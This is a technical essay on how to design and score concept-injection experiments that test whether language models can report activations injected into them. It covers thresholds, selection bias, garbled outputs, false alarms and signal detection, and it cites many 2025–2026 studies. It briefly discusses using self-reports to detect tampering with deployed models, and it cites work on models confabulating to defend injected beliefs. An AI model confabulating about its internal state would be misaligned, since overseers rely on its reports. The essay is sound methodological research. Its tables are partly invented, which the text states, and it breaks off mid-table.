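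Injections into the image tokens show more directly how an injection can come too late. Picture vectors injected at layers 5 to 21 made Gemma report seeing the object (62% of the time at layer 5), but those injected at layers 29 and 37 had no such effect. A separate experiment, which replaced the image's activations from a chosen layer onward, indicated that the relevant image information reaches the text tokens between layers 15 and 25. After that, a concept added to the image tokens is unlikely to affect the answer.

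### How a verbalizer's curve differs

A separate verbalizer does not have to decide whether an injection has occurred, so its curve lacks one cause of silence at low strengths. It still needs enough of the concept in the activation to mention it. Squaring the earlier similarity formula for a perpendicular vector of relative length α gives the concept's share of the altered activation's squared length:

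α² / (1 + α²)

The injected vector's share of the activation is 1% at α = 0.1, 4% at 0.2, 14% at 0.4, 50% at 1 and 80% at 2. Because this share can't exceed 100%, a verbalizer that reads the activation right after the injection should gain less and less as the strength increases. If it reads a later layer, its hit rate can also fall at high strengths, because the injection may have disrupted the computation in between. This happened in the pirate test, where the oracle gave empty answers at the highest strength.

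Bazzani and Mossing varied the injection strength in their test of natural language autoencoders, but their main scores use α = 1. Gemma's best self-reports came at α = 0.2. By the formula, the concept made up about half of the activation's squared length in the verbalizer's test and about 4% in Gemma's. Because the strengths differ so much, comparing the two scores reveals little about which method reads activations better. Gemma's lower strength also doesn't show that self-reports are more sensitive, because the models differ and the useful relative strength varies widely between model families. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, did best at 1.3.

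The layers between the injection and the reading are necessary for a self-report but mostly hinder a verbalizer, as the better readings from earlier layers in Bazzani and Mossing's test suggest. Anyone reporting a verbalizer's result therefore has to give both the injection layer and the reading layer.

### Each concept has its own threshold

The average hit rate can rise smoothly with strength even if no single concept's hit rate does. Suppose a model always names each concept when the strength is within a certain range and never names it otherwise. The ranges below are invented.

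| Concept | α = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | – | hit | hit | hit | – | – | – | – |
| Snow | – | – | hit | hit | hit | – | – | – |
| Milk | – | – | – | hit | hit | hit | – | – |
| Dust | – | – | – | – | hit | hit | hit | – |
| Silver | – | – | – | – | – | hit | hit | hit |
| **Average** | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Each concept switches on and off abruptly, but the average climbs gradually, levels off and falls. With hundreds of concepts, the steps would be too small to see. If concept i switches on at strength θᵢ and off at strength uᵢ, the average hit rate for n concepts is

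H(α) = (number with θᵢ ≤ α − number with uᵢ ≤ α) / n

At α = 5, for example, four of the five concepts have switched on and one of those has switched off again, so the hit rate is (4 − 1)/5 = 60%. The slope of the average curve reflects how widely the thresholds are spread and does not show how gradually the model responds to any one concept.

The model can name all five concepts, but no single strength gives a hit rate above 60%. At strength 4 it names bread, snow and milk but not dust or silver, while at strength 6 it names dust and silver but not bread. An experimenter who tested only one of these strengths would wrongly conclude that the model can't name some of the concepts.

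Real results also differ sharply between concepts. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's detection rates at layer 37 and strength 4 clustered near 0% and above 90%, with a median of 30%. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran five trials with random word choice on each of 150 concepts and counted 32.1% of the trials as successes. If every concept had the same chance of success, the model should have named about 86% of them at least once (1 − 0.679⁵). It named only 70 of the 150, or 47%, so the successes were concentrated in certain concepts.

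Differences in vector length do not seem to explain this. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma was, if anything, slightly less likely to detect concepts with longer vectors (a correlation of −0.15). The gates offer a better explanation. The main gate stayed more active for rarely detected concepts, which suggests that their vectors did not suppress it enough for Gemma to answer "yes".

Macar and colleagues also tested for a threshold directly. They split the 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They then built artificial vectors between the two group averages:

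v = μ_low + t · (μ_high − μ_low)

At t = 0, the vector is the average of the rarely detected concepts, and at t = 1 it is the average of the others. As t increased, the detection rate followed an S-shaped curve and reached 50% at about t = 1.15. This supports a threshold along one direction, but t changes the vector's content as well as its size, so the curve doesn't show how the detection rate for any real concept changes with injection strength.

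A miss is hard to interpret without a curve for each concept. Lindsey observed that the model failed to notice some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others, and took this as a sign of a more genuine failure of introspection. In the invented table, however, the model misses dust at strength 4 only because dust has a higher threshold than bread. Lindsey's main sweep cannot distinguish these explanations, because it used 50 trials with randomly drawn concepts at each setting, or about one trial per concept. Macar and colleagues ran 100 trials per concept, which is enough to rank the concepts, but only at a single layer and strength.

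A fixed setting can also make a model look incapable of the whole task. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares how well a 32-billion-parameter model and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, identify the location of an injection. With the injection at layer 6 and a strength of 4, the probe found the location in 83.1% of trials and the model in only 37.7%. The model's accuracy rose to 89.6% at an injection setting chosen to suit its answers, so the gap at the first setting does not show that the model was unable to report information it had.

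### Choosing a setting without inflating the score

When an experimenter tests many settings, the best score tends to overstate the true hit rate because it is partly luck. Suppose three settings each have a true hit rate of 33% and are each tested on 50 concepts. Chance typically moves each measured rate by about 7 points in either direction. If these errors are independent, the highest of the three will average about 39%. A setting may also happen to suit the particular concepts in the sweep.

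The remedy is to choose the setting on one group of concepts and measure the hit rate on another. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues selected layer 37 and strength 0.2 using 50 concepts, on which Gemma succeeded 38% of the time. On 100 held-out concepts, it succeeded 33% of the time. Selection might cause a drop of about this size, but with so few concepts, a 5-point difference could easily be chance. The 33% is still the better estimate for new concepts. The paper's main figure of 34.7% covers all 150 concepts, including the 50 used for selection.

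Lindsey compared Claude models at each model's best layer and strength and did not describe a held-out set. Choosing the best setting this way can inflate the hit rate by chance, which matters most for the weak models. If a model succeeded in 2% of trials at every setting, and each of 40 settings had 50 trials, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one setting showed 6% or more. Small differences among the lower-scoring models are therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability. Macar and colleagues also seem to have chosen their setting on the concepts they report, but chance would inflate their result much less because they used 500 concepts and many trials for each.

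*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* runs its full sweep with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the experiment's random choices. It chooses the best setting on two seeds, scores it on the third, and repeats this until each seed has served as the test. This safeguard removes much of the luck from the score, but if all the seeds share the same concepts, the setting may still suit those concepts unusually well. The sweep also chooses settings separately for the probe and the model's answers. Their best scores may therefore come from different injections, so comparing them does not measure how much information the model fails to report. The comparison at layer 6 avoids that problem, although the researchers state that they chose this setting after seeing the sweep.

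Excluding some strengths from the analysis can also introduce selection. Lederman and Mahowald tested nine strengths on Llama but kept only four for their main analysis, partly by requiring a detection rate of at least 25% at some layer. That is a sensible way to find strengths that work, but it removes some of the strengths at which the model rarely reports an injection, which raises the average detection rate across the rest.

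A setting that works with one prompt can also fail with another. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma about the injection before asking what it saw, success fell from 34.7% to zero at layer 37, but only from 8.0% to 5.3% at layer 33. Choosing the layer that scored highest under one prompt had favored the layer that was much more sensitive to wording.

### Reporting the whole curve

A full report gives the result for every combination of layer and strength, including the ones that failed. For each combination, it should count correct names, wrong names, denials and unusable answers separately, since a hit rate of 10% could mean that the model detected almost nothing or that most of its answers were incoherent. The strengths should range from a level where the model detects nothing to one where performance has clearly declined, with several steps in between.

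Each combination of layer and strength also needs its own controls. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) covers eight layers and five strengths, with ten concepts and ten sentences for each combination. Strong injections in early layers caused a general shift toward answering "yes", which explained their apparently high detection accuracy. An experimenter who chose the highest-scoring setting could have picked one that scored well because of this bias.

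Averaging over strengths, as Lederman and Mahowald do, avoids relying on a single peak, but the average depends on which strengths the experimenter includes. In the invented table, the average is 37.5% over strengths 1 to 8 and 55% over strengths 3 to 6. It is more informative to give the range of strengths where the hit rate stays above half its maximum and the median threshold across concepts. In the table, that range is 3 to 7 and the median threshold is 4.

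With real data, testing more strengths also inflates the share of concepts that the model names at one or more of them (100% in the table), because each added strength gives the model another chance at a lucky hit. To avoid this, the experimenter can choose each concept's best strength using half of its trials and calculate the hit rate from the other half. A grid of 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths with ten trials each requires 17,500 runs, fewer than a third of the number that Lederman and Mahowald ran on Qwen for their main analysis.

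## When a strong injection garbles the answer

Beyond a certain strength, an injection prevents the model from giving a usable answer. If the output is "bread bread bread", the experimenter can't tell whether the model detected the injection, and has to count the trial as a miss, discard it or accept the word as a hit. Studies handle such trials differently, so their hit rates are hard to compare.

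### From odd answers to unreadable text

The mildest problem is a denial followed by a mention of the concept. In the "oceans" answer quoted earlier, the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. The answer is readable and responds to the question. Lindsey allows that the model may have registered the concept but that something else, such as an impulse to refuse, kept it from saying so.

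At high injection strengths, the concept dominates the answer. With "dust" injected, a model described "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" as if it could see one. With "vegetables", the answer was "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which Lindsey treats as a loss of identity because a language model does not eat. With "poetry", the answer began "I find poetry as a living breath" and never addressed the question. At still higher strengths, the text is often unreadable.

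A search for only the word "dust" would count the answer about the speck of dust as a hit. Under Lindsey's grading instructions, an answer of the form "Yes, I detect a [word]" fails because it suggests the model is physically detecting an object rather than reporting a thought about it.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer an explanation of why a strong push ends in repetition. They analyze a simplified language model in which an injection of strength α changes the probability of each possible next word z as follows:

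p(z) after injection ∝ p(z) before injection · e^(α · M(z))

M(z) measures how much more likely a word is in contexts with the concept than in contexts without it. Each extra unit of α therefore multiplies a word's weight by a fixed factor, and the model rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. In this invented example, the factor is 1 for ordinary words, 5 for "bread" and 10 for "dough".

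| Next word | α = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary word | 90% | 62% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
| "bread" | 9% | 31% | 54% | 51% | 12% |
| "dough" | 1% | 7% | 24% | 45% | 88% |

As the injection gets stronger, "bread" becomes more likely and then less likely again, because "dough" has a larger factor and eventually overtakes it. If the injection continues throughout the answer, the same word tends to be the most likely at every position, and the model writes "dough dough dough". Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" at lower strengths, where the model favors words related to the concept but still has a range of words to choose from. The strength at which a word's probability peaks also depends on the context, so a strength that suits one prompt can be too high for another.

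The theory's predictions were tested on eleven language models. It explains repetition better than it explains a model that talks as if it eats vegetables, because the theory treats a concept as a set of words and leaves out the layers that would process the injected vector.

Standard benchmarks do not reliably reveal this damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports experiments that amplified and suppressed personality traits in small open models. Declines in the models' knowledge or fluency scores did not predict the loss of coherence. Coherence also collapsed earlier and more steeply when steering toward an extreme persona than toward neutral behavior. A known-answer test pushes the model toward a concept, so it probably resembles the more damaging case.

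### A fluent description of a damaged activation

In a verbalizer test, the tested model might not write anything. In the steering-sensitivity test by Bazzani and Mossing, for example, it only reads a web page. Since the injection does not affect the verbalizer's layers, the verbalizer can write a fluent description of an activation that no ordinary text would produce.

By the earlier calculation for a perpendicular vector, rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its former size at a relative strength of 1, 45% at 2 and 24% at 4. A verbalizer that mentions only bread at a strength of 4 may be describing the activation quite accurately, because little of the web page is left in it.

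Bazzani and Mossing's judge looks for the concept and also decides whether the text is severely degenerate, meaning incoherent repetition, garbage tokens or no meaningful content. A degenerate description from a verbalizer can show that the verbalizer has broken down, but not that the activation is damaged. Degenerate text is a sign of damage to the tested model when the steered model wrote it itself.

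Both kinds of damage can occur together. At the highest strength in the pirate test, neither the tested model nor the oracle produced usable text.

### What happens to a damaged answer

The four studies below use different definitions of damage and treat damaged answers differently.

| Study | What counts as damage | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | The answer is incoherent, ignores the question or contains hallucinations | Counts as a miss |
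| Lederman and Mahowald | The answer is garbled, off-topic or hallucinated | Drops out of the calculation |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | The answer does not follow the required format | Counts as a miss |
| Bazzani and Mossing | The description is severely degenerate | None, because only the presence of the concept counts |

Lederman and Mahowald sort answers into five classes and keep two: coherent answers about mental states, and answers in which the model denies having thoughts or being able to introspect. They discard the other three as uninformative about introspection. The boundaries between the classes affect the results. The remark about the calm ocean could count as a coherent denial, which would lower the detection rate. It could also count as a hallucination, since that class includes non sequiturs, and would then be excluded.

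Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues avoid such judgments by requiring three labeled fields, which a program reads. This rule is easy to reproduce, but a well-formed answer can still be nonsense. Under strong injections into the image tokens, Gemma often named a default object such as "cat" as what it saw, then gave a matching thought such as "curiosity".

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 injection trials and gets 20 hits, 50 readable misses and 30 garbled answers. Under Lindsey's rule, the hit rate is 20/100 = 20%. Under Lederman and Mahowald's rule, it is 20/70 = 29%. The first figure is the chance that a trial produces a correct, readable report, and the second is the chance that a readable report is correct.

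The 29% shows how well the model would have done without the damage only if the garbled trials would have succeeded as often as the readable ones. If all 30 garbled trials would have been misses, the overall rate would have been 20%, and if all would have been hits, 50%. The readable trials may well be unrepresentative, since the vectors that garble an answer could be the ones with the strongest effect on the model.

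The scoring rule can also change which strength looks best. The table below uses invented results for 100 trials at each strength.

| Strength | Garbled answers | Hits | Hits as a share of all trials | Hits as a share of readable answers | Answers containing the concept's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 18% | 19% | 30% |
| 3 | 10 | 23 | **23%** | 26% | 45% |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 20% | 29% | 60% |
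| 6 | 70 | 12 | 12% | 40% | 85% |
| 8 | 96 | 2 | 2% | **50%** | **97%** |

Strength 3 has the highest hit rate when all trials count. Excluding garbled answers makes strength 8 the highest, but its 50% hit rate comes from four readable answers. Strength 8 is also highest if any mention of the concept counts as a hit, although the model is almost completely unusable at that strength.

Lederman and Mahowald exclude any strength at which fewer than 5% of answers are coherent at some layer. In the table, a 5% minimum would remove strength 8 but keep strength 6, which would then look best at 40%. The limit is also low for their own experiment with 821 concepts, where a setting with 5% coherence leaves only about 41 answers to analyze.

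Their results may show the same effect. Qwen's coherence drops sharply around layers 65 to 75, and its rate of correct naming peaks at layer 70. That rate counts only readable answers, so it would be lower as a share of all trials and might peak at a different layer. Llama's coherence collapsed almost completely at strength 11, which the main analysis leaves out.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues use a much stricter limit, excluding every combination of layer and strength at which fewer than half of the answers follow the format. A similar limit would exclude strengths 6 and 8 in the invented table, so the best strength would be 3 or 4, depending on whether garbled answers count.

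### Naming a word and copying a sentence

Another of Lindsey's experiments measures both hits and damage under the same injection. It injects a concept vector only at the tokens of an unrelated sentence in the prompt, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly". In one run, the model has to say what word it thinks about when it reads the sentence, and in another it has to repeat the sentence.

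The model has up to five tokens to name a word. Claude Sonnet 4 then receives this answer and a list of ten words, including the injected concept, and picks the word most closely related to the answer. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the copying task, a program checks that the whole sentence appears in the answer, ignoring capitalization. Lindsey counts a combination of sentence and concept as a success only if the model passes both tasks.

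The naming task alone would be a poor measure of damage because the judge has to choose something from the list, so a broken fragment such as "breadbre" could easily count as "bread". The copying task can show whether the same injection has stopped the model from reading the sentence. Scoring both tasks on the same combinations is also more informative than reporting two averages, because a model that names 80% of the concepts and copies 50% of the sentences could pass both tasks in anywhere from 30% to 50% of cases.

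Lindsey tested strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Opus 4.1 could do both tasks at intermediate strengths within a range of layers, and did best at the layer about two thirds of the way through the model, the same layer as in the main experiment. At their best settings, all the Claude models scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest. However, both prompts include the instruction "Answer immediately", and the Opus models did substantially worse without it.

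A correct copy shows that the model can still read the sentence, but not that the injected activations are intact. An injection two thirds of the way through the model doesn't change the activations in earlier layers, and the model may be copying the words from those. The injection also stops before the answer begins, so a model that passes this test could still produce garbled text in the main experiment, where the injection continues while the model writes.

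Lindsey used the same copying task as a check when he asked models whether they had meant to say an out-of-place word. A verbalizer test could include a similar check by requiring the description to name both the injected concept and the subject of the web page. A description that mentioned only bread would then fail, even if it was fluent.

### Choosing an operating point

The operating point is the combination of layer and strength used for the final test. To choose it, an experimenter can plot each setting with the garbling rate on the horizontal axis and the share of all trials that are hits on the vertical axis. In the invented table, strength 3 gives more hits than strength 4 (23 versus 20) and less garbling (10 versus 30), so there is no reason to use strength 4. The same comparison rules out strengths 6 and 8. Moving from strength 2 to strength 3 is a trade-off, because it adds five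 hits and six garbled answers.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) includes a similar plot for steering a model toward seven "question modes". The plot shows how well the output fits the intended mode against a score for fluency and format. As strength increased, the fit generally improved at first while fluency stayed high, but fluency declined at large strengths. The initial improvement was less clear for two of the modes. A separate plot of fit against strength connects only the points with a fluency score above 4.0, leaving the damaged settings visible but unconnected.

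*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested 224 settings for steering a story between calm and stormy prose, combining 28 layers with eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5. Steering was most effective in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence got worse as the strength increased. The final method uses eight of these settings, chosen for both effectiveness and coherence, and switches between them as the text progresses.

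An experimenter can't assume that every task has a usable steering setting. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, tried ordinary steering on eight pairs of topics at four settings each, and none of the 32 outputs was both coherent and about the new topic. Twenty-six were degenerate, and the other six kept the original topic. That task is harder than a known-answer test, because the model has to abandon the topic in its prompt and not merely report an extra one.

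The experimenter can set a limit on garbling before looking at the hits, discard every setting that exceeds it, and choose the remaining setting with the most hits. With a limit of 10%, this procedure selects strength 3 in the invented table. The experimenter should apply the same coherence rule to control trials, because some answers may fail it even without an injection.

Each version of a model needs its own injection strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* usually uses a strength of 4 for Gemma, but it uses 2 when comparing Gemma with a version modified to refuse less, because the modified version loses coherence at higher strengths. At strength 4, the comparison would have mixed differences in how the two versions report injected concepts with the modified version's loss of coherence.

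Random vectors, often used as a control, can also do more damage than concept vectors of the same relative length. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues started the injection before the question, random vectors broke the format of nearly all of Gemma's answers, while concept vectors at the same strength still produced successes. The random vectors produced no reports of an injection, but this is weak evidence that Gemma failed to detect them, since hardly any of its answers could have contained a report.

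### A concept's name in garbled text

The concept's name appearing in garbled text mainly shows that the vector makes that word more likely. In the "dough" example, the word reaches a probability of 88% even though nothing in the simplified model detects an injection or answers a question about one. The name can help check whether the vector is labeled correctly, but it adds little evidence that the model can report its internal state.

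Lindsey's tests with questions unrelated to the model's thoughts support this reading. He injected the same concept vectors while asking Opus 4.1 questions such as whether most spiders have six legs. The model mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength increased. At high enough strengths, its answers were incoherent and amounted to neither yes nor no. This did not happen at strength 2, so general incoherence probably does not explain the successful reports at that strength.

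Automatic scoring can count garbled answers as successes. In Ou's steering test, a word-matching classifier labeled the repetitive outputs as being about the injected topic, and only reading them showed that they were degenerate. Outputs therefore need a coherence check before any search for the concept's name.

A garbled answer is not good evidence of inability either, because the model may have detected the concept before its output broke down. Shorter answers can avoid some of the damage, since the first token often shows whether the model reports detection. However, a one-token answer can hide the damage, because a model that is no longer processing the question correctly can still output "yes". A test with such short answers therefore needs a separate check for damage, such as the copying task, at the same layer and strength.

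## False alarms when nothing is injected

A hit rate means little without control trials, which repeat the test with nothing injected. For example, a verbalizer that mentioned books in every description would score 100% on the concept "book" with or without an injection.

Control trials can produce detection false alarms, which are claims that an injection occurred, and naming false alarms, which are mentions of the concept under test. Because a control trial has no injected concept, the experimenter has to assign one to check for in the report, usually the concept from the matching injection trial. A false report of an injected "apple" concept is always a detection false alarm, but it is a naming false alarm only if the assigned concept is "apple". Verbalizer outputs usually contain no claims about injections, so only naming false alarms matter for verbalizers.

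### Claims of an injection in control trials

None of the production Claude models Lindsey tested claimed an injection in 100 control trials. Some of the "helpful-only" versions trained to avoid refusals had high false alarm rates, as base models generally did. The rate also depends on the question. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Its answer suggested awareness of the injected concept in only 2 of the 50 injection trials.

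In the vision-language study by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 3 of 972 control trials. With a paraphrased prompt, it reported one for 93% of pictures of objects. The thoughts it reported were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. The picture may well have activated those associations, but nobody had injected them, so they count as false alarms. InternVL3.5-8B made the same error with the standard prompt, reporting an injection in 150 of 151 controls, but never with the plain gray image.

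### Sensitivity and readiness to say yes

The simplest comparison subtracts the false alarm rate F from the hit rate H, where both rates count the same kind of answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use an accuracy score that contains the same information. It averages the share of injection trials with a "yes" and the share of control trials with a "no":

accuracy = ½ · [H + (1 − F)] = ½ + ½ · (H − F)

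A model that always answers "yes" scores 50%, and so does one that always answers "no".

The difference H − F still depends on how readily a model says yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates this readiness from the ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart. It assumes that every trial produces some amount of evidence for an injection, and that the model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies between trials along a bell curve, and an injection shifts the whole curve upward. The sensitivity index d′ is the size of that shift in standard deviations. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two curves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

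d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A positive c means the model is biased toward answering "no".

With a gray image, Gemma reported 44.7% of injections, and its false alarm rate was 3/972, or 0.31%. Since z(0.447) = −0.13 and z(0.0031) = −2.74,

d′ = −0.13 − (−2.74) = 2.61

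c = −½ · (−0.13 − 2.74) = 1.44

By this measure, Gemma distinguishes well between trials with and without an injection but has a strong bias against reporting one. The same calculation gives the last column below. The figures for the base version and the version modified to refuse less come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

| Model and setting | Claims with an injection | Claims without | Difference in points | d′ |
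|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, gray image | 44.7% | 0.3% | 44.4 | 2.61 |
| Gemma-3-27B, modified to refuse less | 63.8% | 7.3% | 56.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, "anything unusual?" | 42% | 20% | 22 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B, base version | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% | −2.8 to −0.6 | −0.07 to −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B, paraphrased prompt, object in view | 92.0% | 93% | −1 | −0.07 |

The last two rows show no discrimination, although the paraphrased prompt has the highest rate of claims in the table. The ranking of the first two rows depends on the measure. The modified Gemma has the larger difference, but its false alarm rate is more than 20 times as high, which lowers its d′.

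The Gemma in the first row detects some concepts almost always and others almost never, so its evidence probably doesn't follow a single bell curve. If it did, Gemma could report about 87% of injections by accepting the same 7.3% false alarm rate. But a lower threshold might add false alarms without catching many of the concepts it misses, so it is better to report H and F alongside d′.

d′ also has no finite value when a model raises no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to replace zero with half a false alarm, so that 0 in 100 becomes 0.5%, but d′ then depends on the number of controls. Before the modification, Gemma reported 10.8% of injections at the same strength and raised no false alarms. Its d′ would be 1.34 with 100 controls and 2.05 with 1,000, compared with 1.81 for the modified version. Without the number of controls, we can't tell from d′ whether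 the modification made Gemma more sensitive or only more willing to say yes.

### Subtracting the wrong rate

Lindsey scores each model by subtracting the share of control trials in which it claimed any injection from the share of injection trials in which it detected and correctly named the concept. Only the injection-trial rate requires the model to name the right concept. Suppose a model claims an injection in 60% of injection trials and names the right concept in 20%. In control trials, it claims an injection 40% of the time but names the assigned concept only 1% of the time. Its score is −20 percentage points, even though it both claims injections and names the concept more often in injection trials than in control trials.

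| Comparison | Calculation | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with claims | 60 − 40 | +20 |
| Correct names with chance names | 20 − 1 | +19 |
| Correct names with claims | 20 − 40 | −20 |

Both like-for-like comparisons show that the model's answers depend on the injection, but the mixed one gives a negative score. The mixed score isn't misleading for the production Claude models, because they raised no false alarms. For base models, it can hide a real ability to tell when a concept was injected, so Lindsey's finding that none of them scored above zero is weaker evidence than it appears. The result for Gemma's base version is more convincing because it compares claims with claims.

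With the paraphrased prompt and an unrelated object in view, Gemma correctly named both the object and the injected concept in 21.3% of trials. Random guessing among the 150 concepts would be right only 0.7% of the time, and the false alarms were associations with the visible object. The concept Gemma named therefore depended on the injection, even though its "yes" carried no information about whether one had occurred. Subtracting the 93% false alarm rate from the 21.3% would give about −72 points and hide that dependence.

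An experimenter can also estimate how often answers match a concept by chance, without running the model again, by scoring the answers from injection trials against concepts other than the one injected. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this for the standard prompt and found no matches in 150 trials. This check also catches a judge that accepts loosely related answers.

### What zero false alarms can rule out

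A model that raises no false alarms in 100 trials may still have a false alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent controls all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 100 controls produce no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 3.0%. At any higher rate, all 100 controls would be clean less than 5% of the time.

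| Study | False alarms | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | 0 in 30 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 0 in 50 | 0% | 5.8% |
| Lindsey, production Claude models | 0 in 100 | 0% | 3.0% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B | 3 in 972 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The 3 false alarms in 972 trials are stronger evidence of a low false alarm rate than any of the results above with zero false alarms. The upper bound on this rate matters most where detections are rare. No plausible false alarm rate could explain Qwen's 54% detection rate at layer 30, but because there were only 30 controls, the detections behind its 3.6% rate at layer 80 could all be false alarms.

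The formula also assumes that each control is an independent chance for an error. If the model always picks its most likely next word, the same prompt and image produce the same answer, and 100 repeats give no more information than one. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues mostly ran their models this way, so their controls had to differ in the image or the wording. Choosing words at random makes repeats informative, but only about that prompt.

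### When real injections are rare

Half of the trials in a typical experiment contain an injection. If someone used self-reports to check for tampering with a deployed model, real injections would presumably be much rarer, and even a low false alarm rate could produce mostly false claims. If a share π of conversations contains an injection, the share of claims that are true is

π · H / [π · H + (1 − π) · F]

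Suppose someone injects a concept in 100 of 100,000 conversations, and a model reports 20% of the injections, or 20 in total. If its false alarm rate is 3%, the highest rate consistent with 100 clean controls, it also raises 2,997 false alarms in the other 99,900 conversations. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its claims would then be true. The table gives the share of true claims for other combinations.

| Conversations with an injection | F = 3% | F = 0.3% | F = 0.03% |
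|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 87% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 40% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 6% | 40% |

With the same 3% false alarm rate, 87% of claims would be true in the laboratory but only 0.7% in the rarest case. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.03% would take about 10,000 controls with no false alarms.

Asking the model to name the concept doesn't remove this problem. An experimenter can discard a claim that names the wrong concept, but an auditor doesn't know the right one and so can't tell a false report of "apple" from a true one. For auditing, the false alarm rate that matters is therefore the one for detection.

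### A sham for every trial

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, built a benchmark that pairs altered runs with controls called sham runs. In an altered run, the model works on an ordinary test question, such as an arithmetic problem, while software changes part of its computation, for example by zeroing, scaling or replacing activations. The model then answers questions about whether anything changed. The sham run uses the same test question and follow-up questions but alters nothing. The alterations have no concept label, so the benchmark tests detection but not naming.

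None of the eight open models, which have between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, distinguished altered runs from shams better than chance. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in all 94 altered runs and all 96 shams with a readable answer. Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs but also in 89.5% of shams, so its detection rate alone would be misleading.

Mistral's small gap shows why the number of pairs matters. Its d′ was 0.37 in 74 pairs but only 0.02 in a larger set of 3,646 pairs. Across the larger sets for Mistral and Qwen, which total 11,216 pairs, claims of a change were 0.14 percentage points more common in altered runs. That is 50.07% on the accuracy scale above, and Ferrara's analysis puts the true value below 50.15%. The other six models had far fewer pairs, so their individual results are much less precise.

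Even the sign of such a small effect depends on how the experimenter treats unreadable answers. Ferrara found a pooled d′ of +0.004 after dropping pairs with an unreadable answer, and −0.12 after counting those answers as no report of a change. Both rules can bias the comparison, because unreadable answers may not be equally common in the two conditions. In a separate set of tests, they made up 14.4% of answers in altered runs and 11.1% in sham runs.

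When a model almost never says yes, a single "yes" can also inflate d′. The largest d′ in those tests was 0.232, with an accuracy of 50.26%, for 192 pairs in which the software had altered sparse-autoencoder features. One "yes" among the altered runs and none among the sham runs would produce exactly these two numbers.

A model can succeed on this benchmark. Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations of this kind. Tested on directions it had not seen in training, the copy was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams. Its d′ of 5.15 is the highest possible with 100 trials of each kind and the half-error correction. A simple classifier reading the original Qwen's activations also identified altered runs, with 95.8% accuracy.

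Some of this information reached Qwen's answers. Although it always said nothing had changed, its stated confidence averaged 0.86 in shams and 0.62 in altered runs. A d′ of zero for yes-or-no answers therefore doesn't rule out information elsewhere in the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues look for such information by measuring how much an injection raises the probability of "yes" compared with control trials, even when the model answers "no".

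Ferrara concludes that current open models can't introspect on this class of internal event, but Gemma-3-27B clearly distinguished concept vectors from no injection. The two results are compatible because Gemma-3-27B is larger than any of the eight models Ferrara tested, and a concept vector differs from zeroed or scaled activations.

### Words that a verbalizer mentions anyway

A verbalizer falsely names some words much more often than others. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured these false alarms using 20 copies of each of four models, with each copy fine-tuned to conceal a different secret word. They gave the autoencoder the difference between a copy's activations and the original model's, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each of the 20 words. In the resulting table, which has one row per copy and one column per word, diagonal entries are hits and all others are false alarms.

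Most words rarely appeared as false alarms, but "book" appeared in 40% of readings of Qwen2.5-7B copies that concealed some other word. "Song" was also a common false alarm, but less so than "book". Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute the high hit rates for these two words to how often they appear even when another word is concealed.

An experimenter can build the same kind of table for injected concepts and add a row for control trials. The numbers below are invented and show the percentage of descriptions that mention each word.

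| Injected concept | "bread" | "book" | "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 55 | 38 | 1 |
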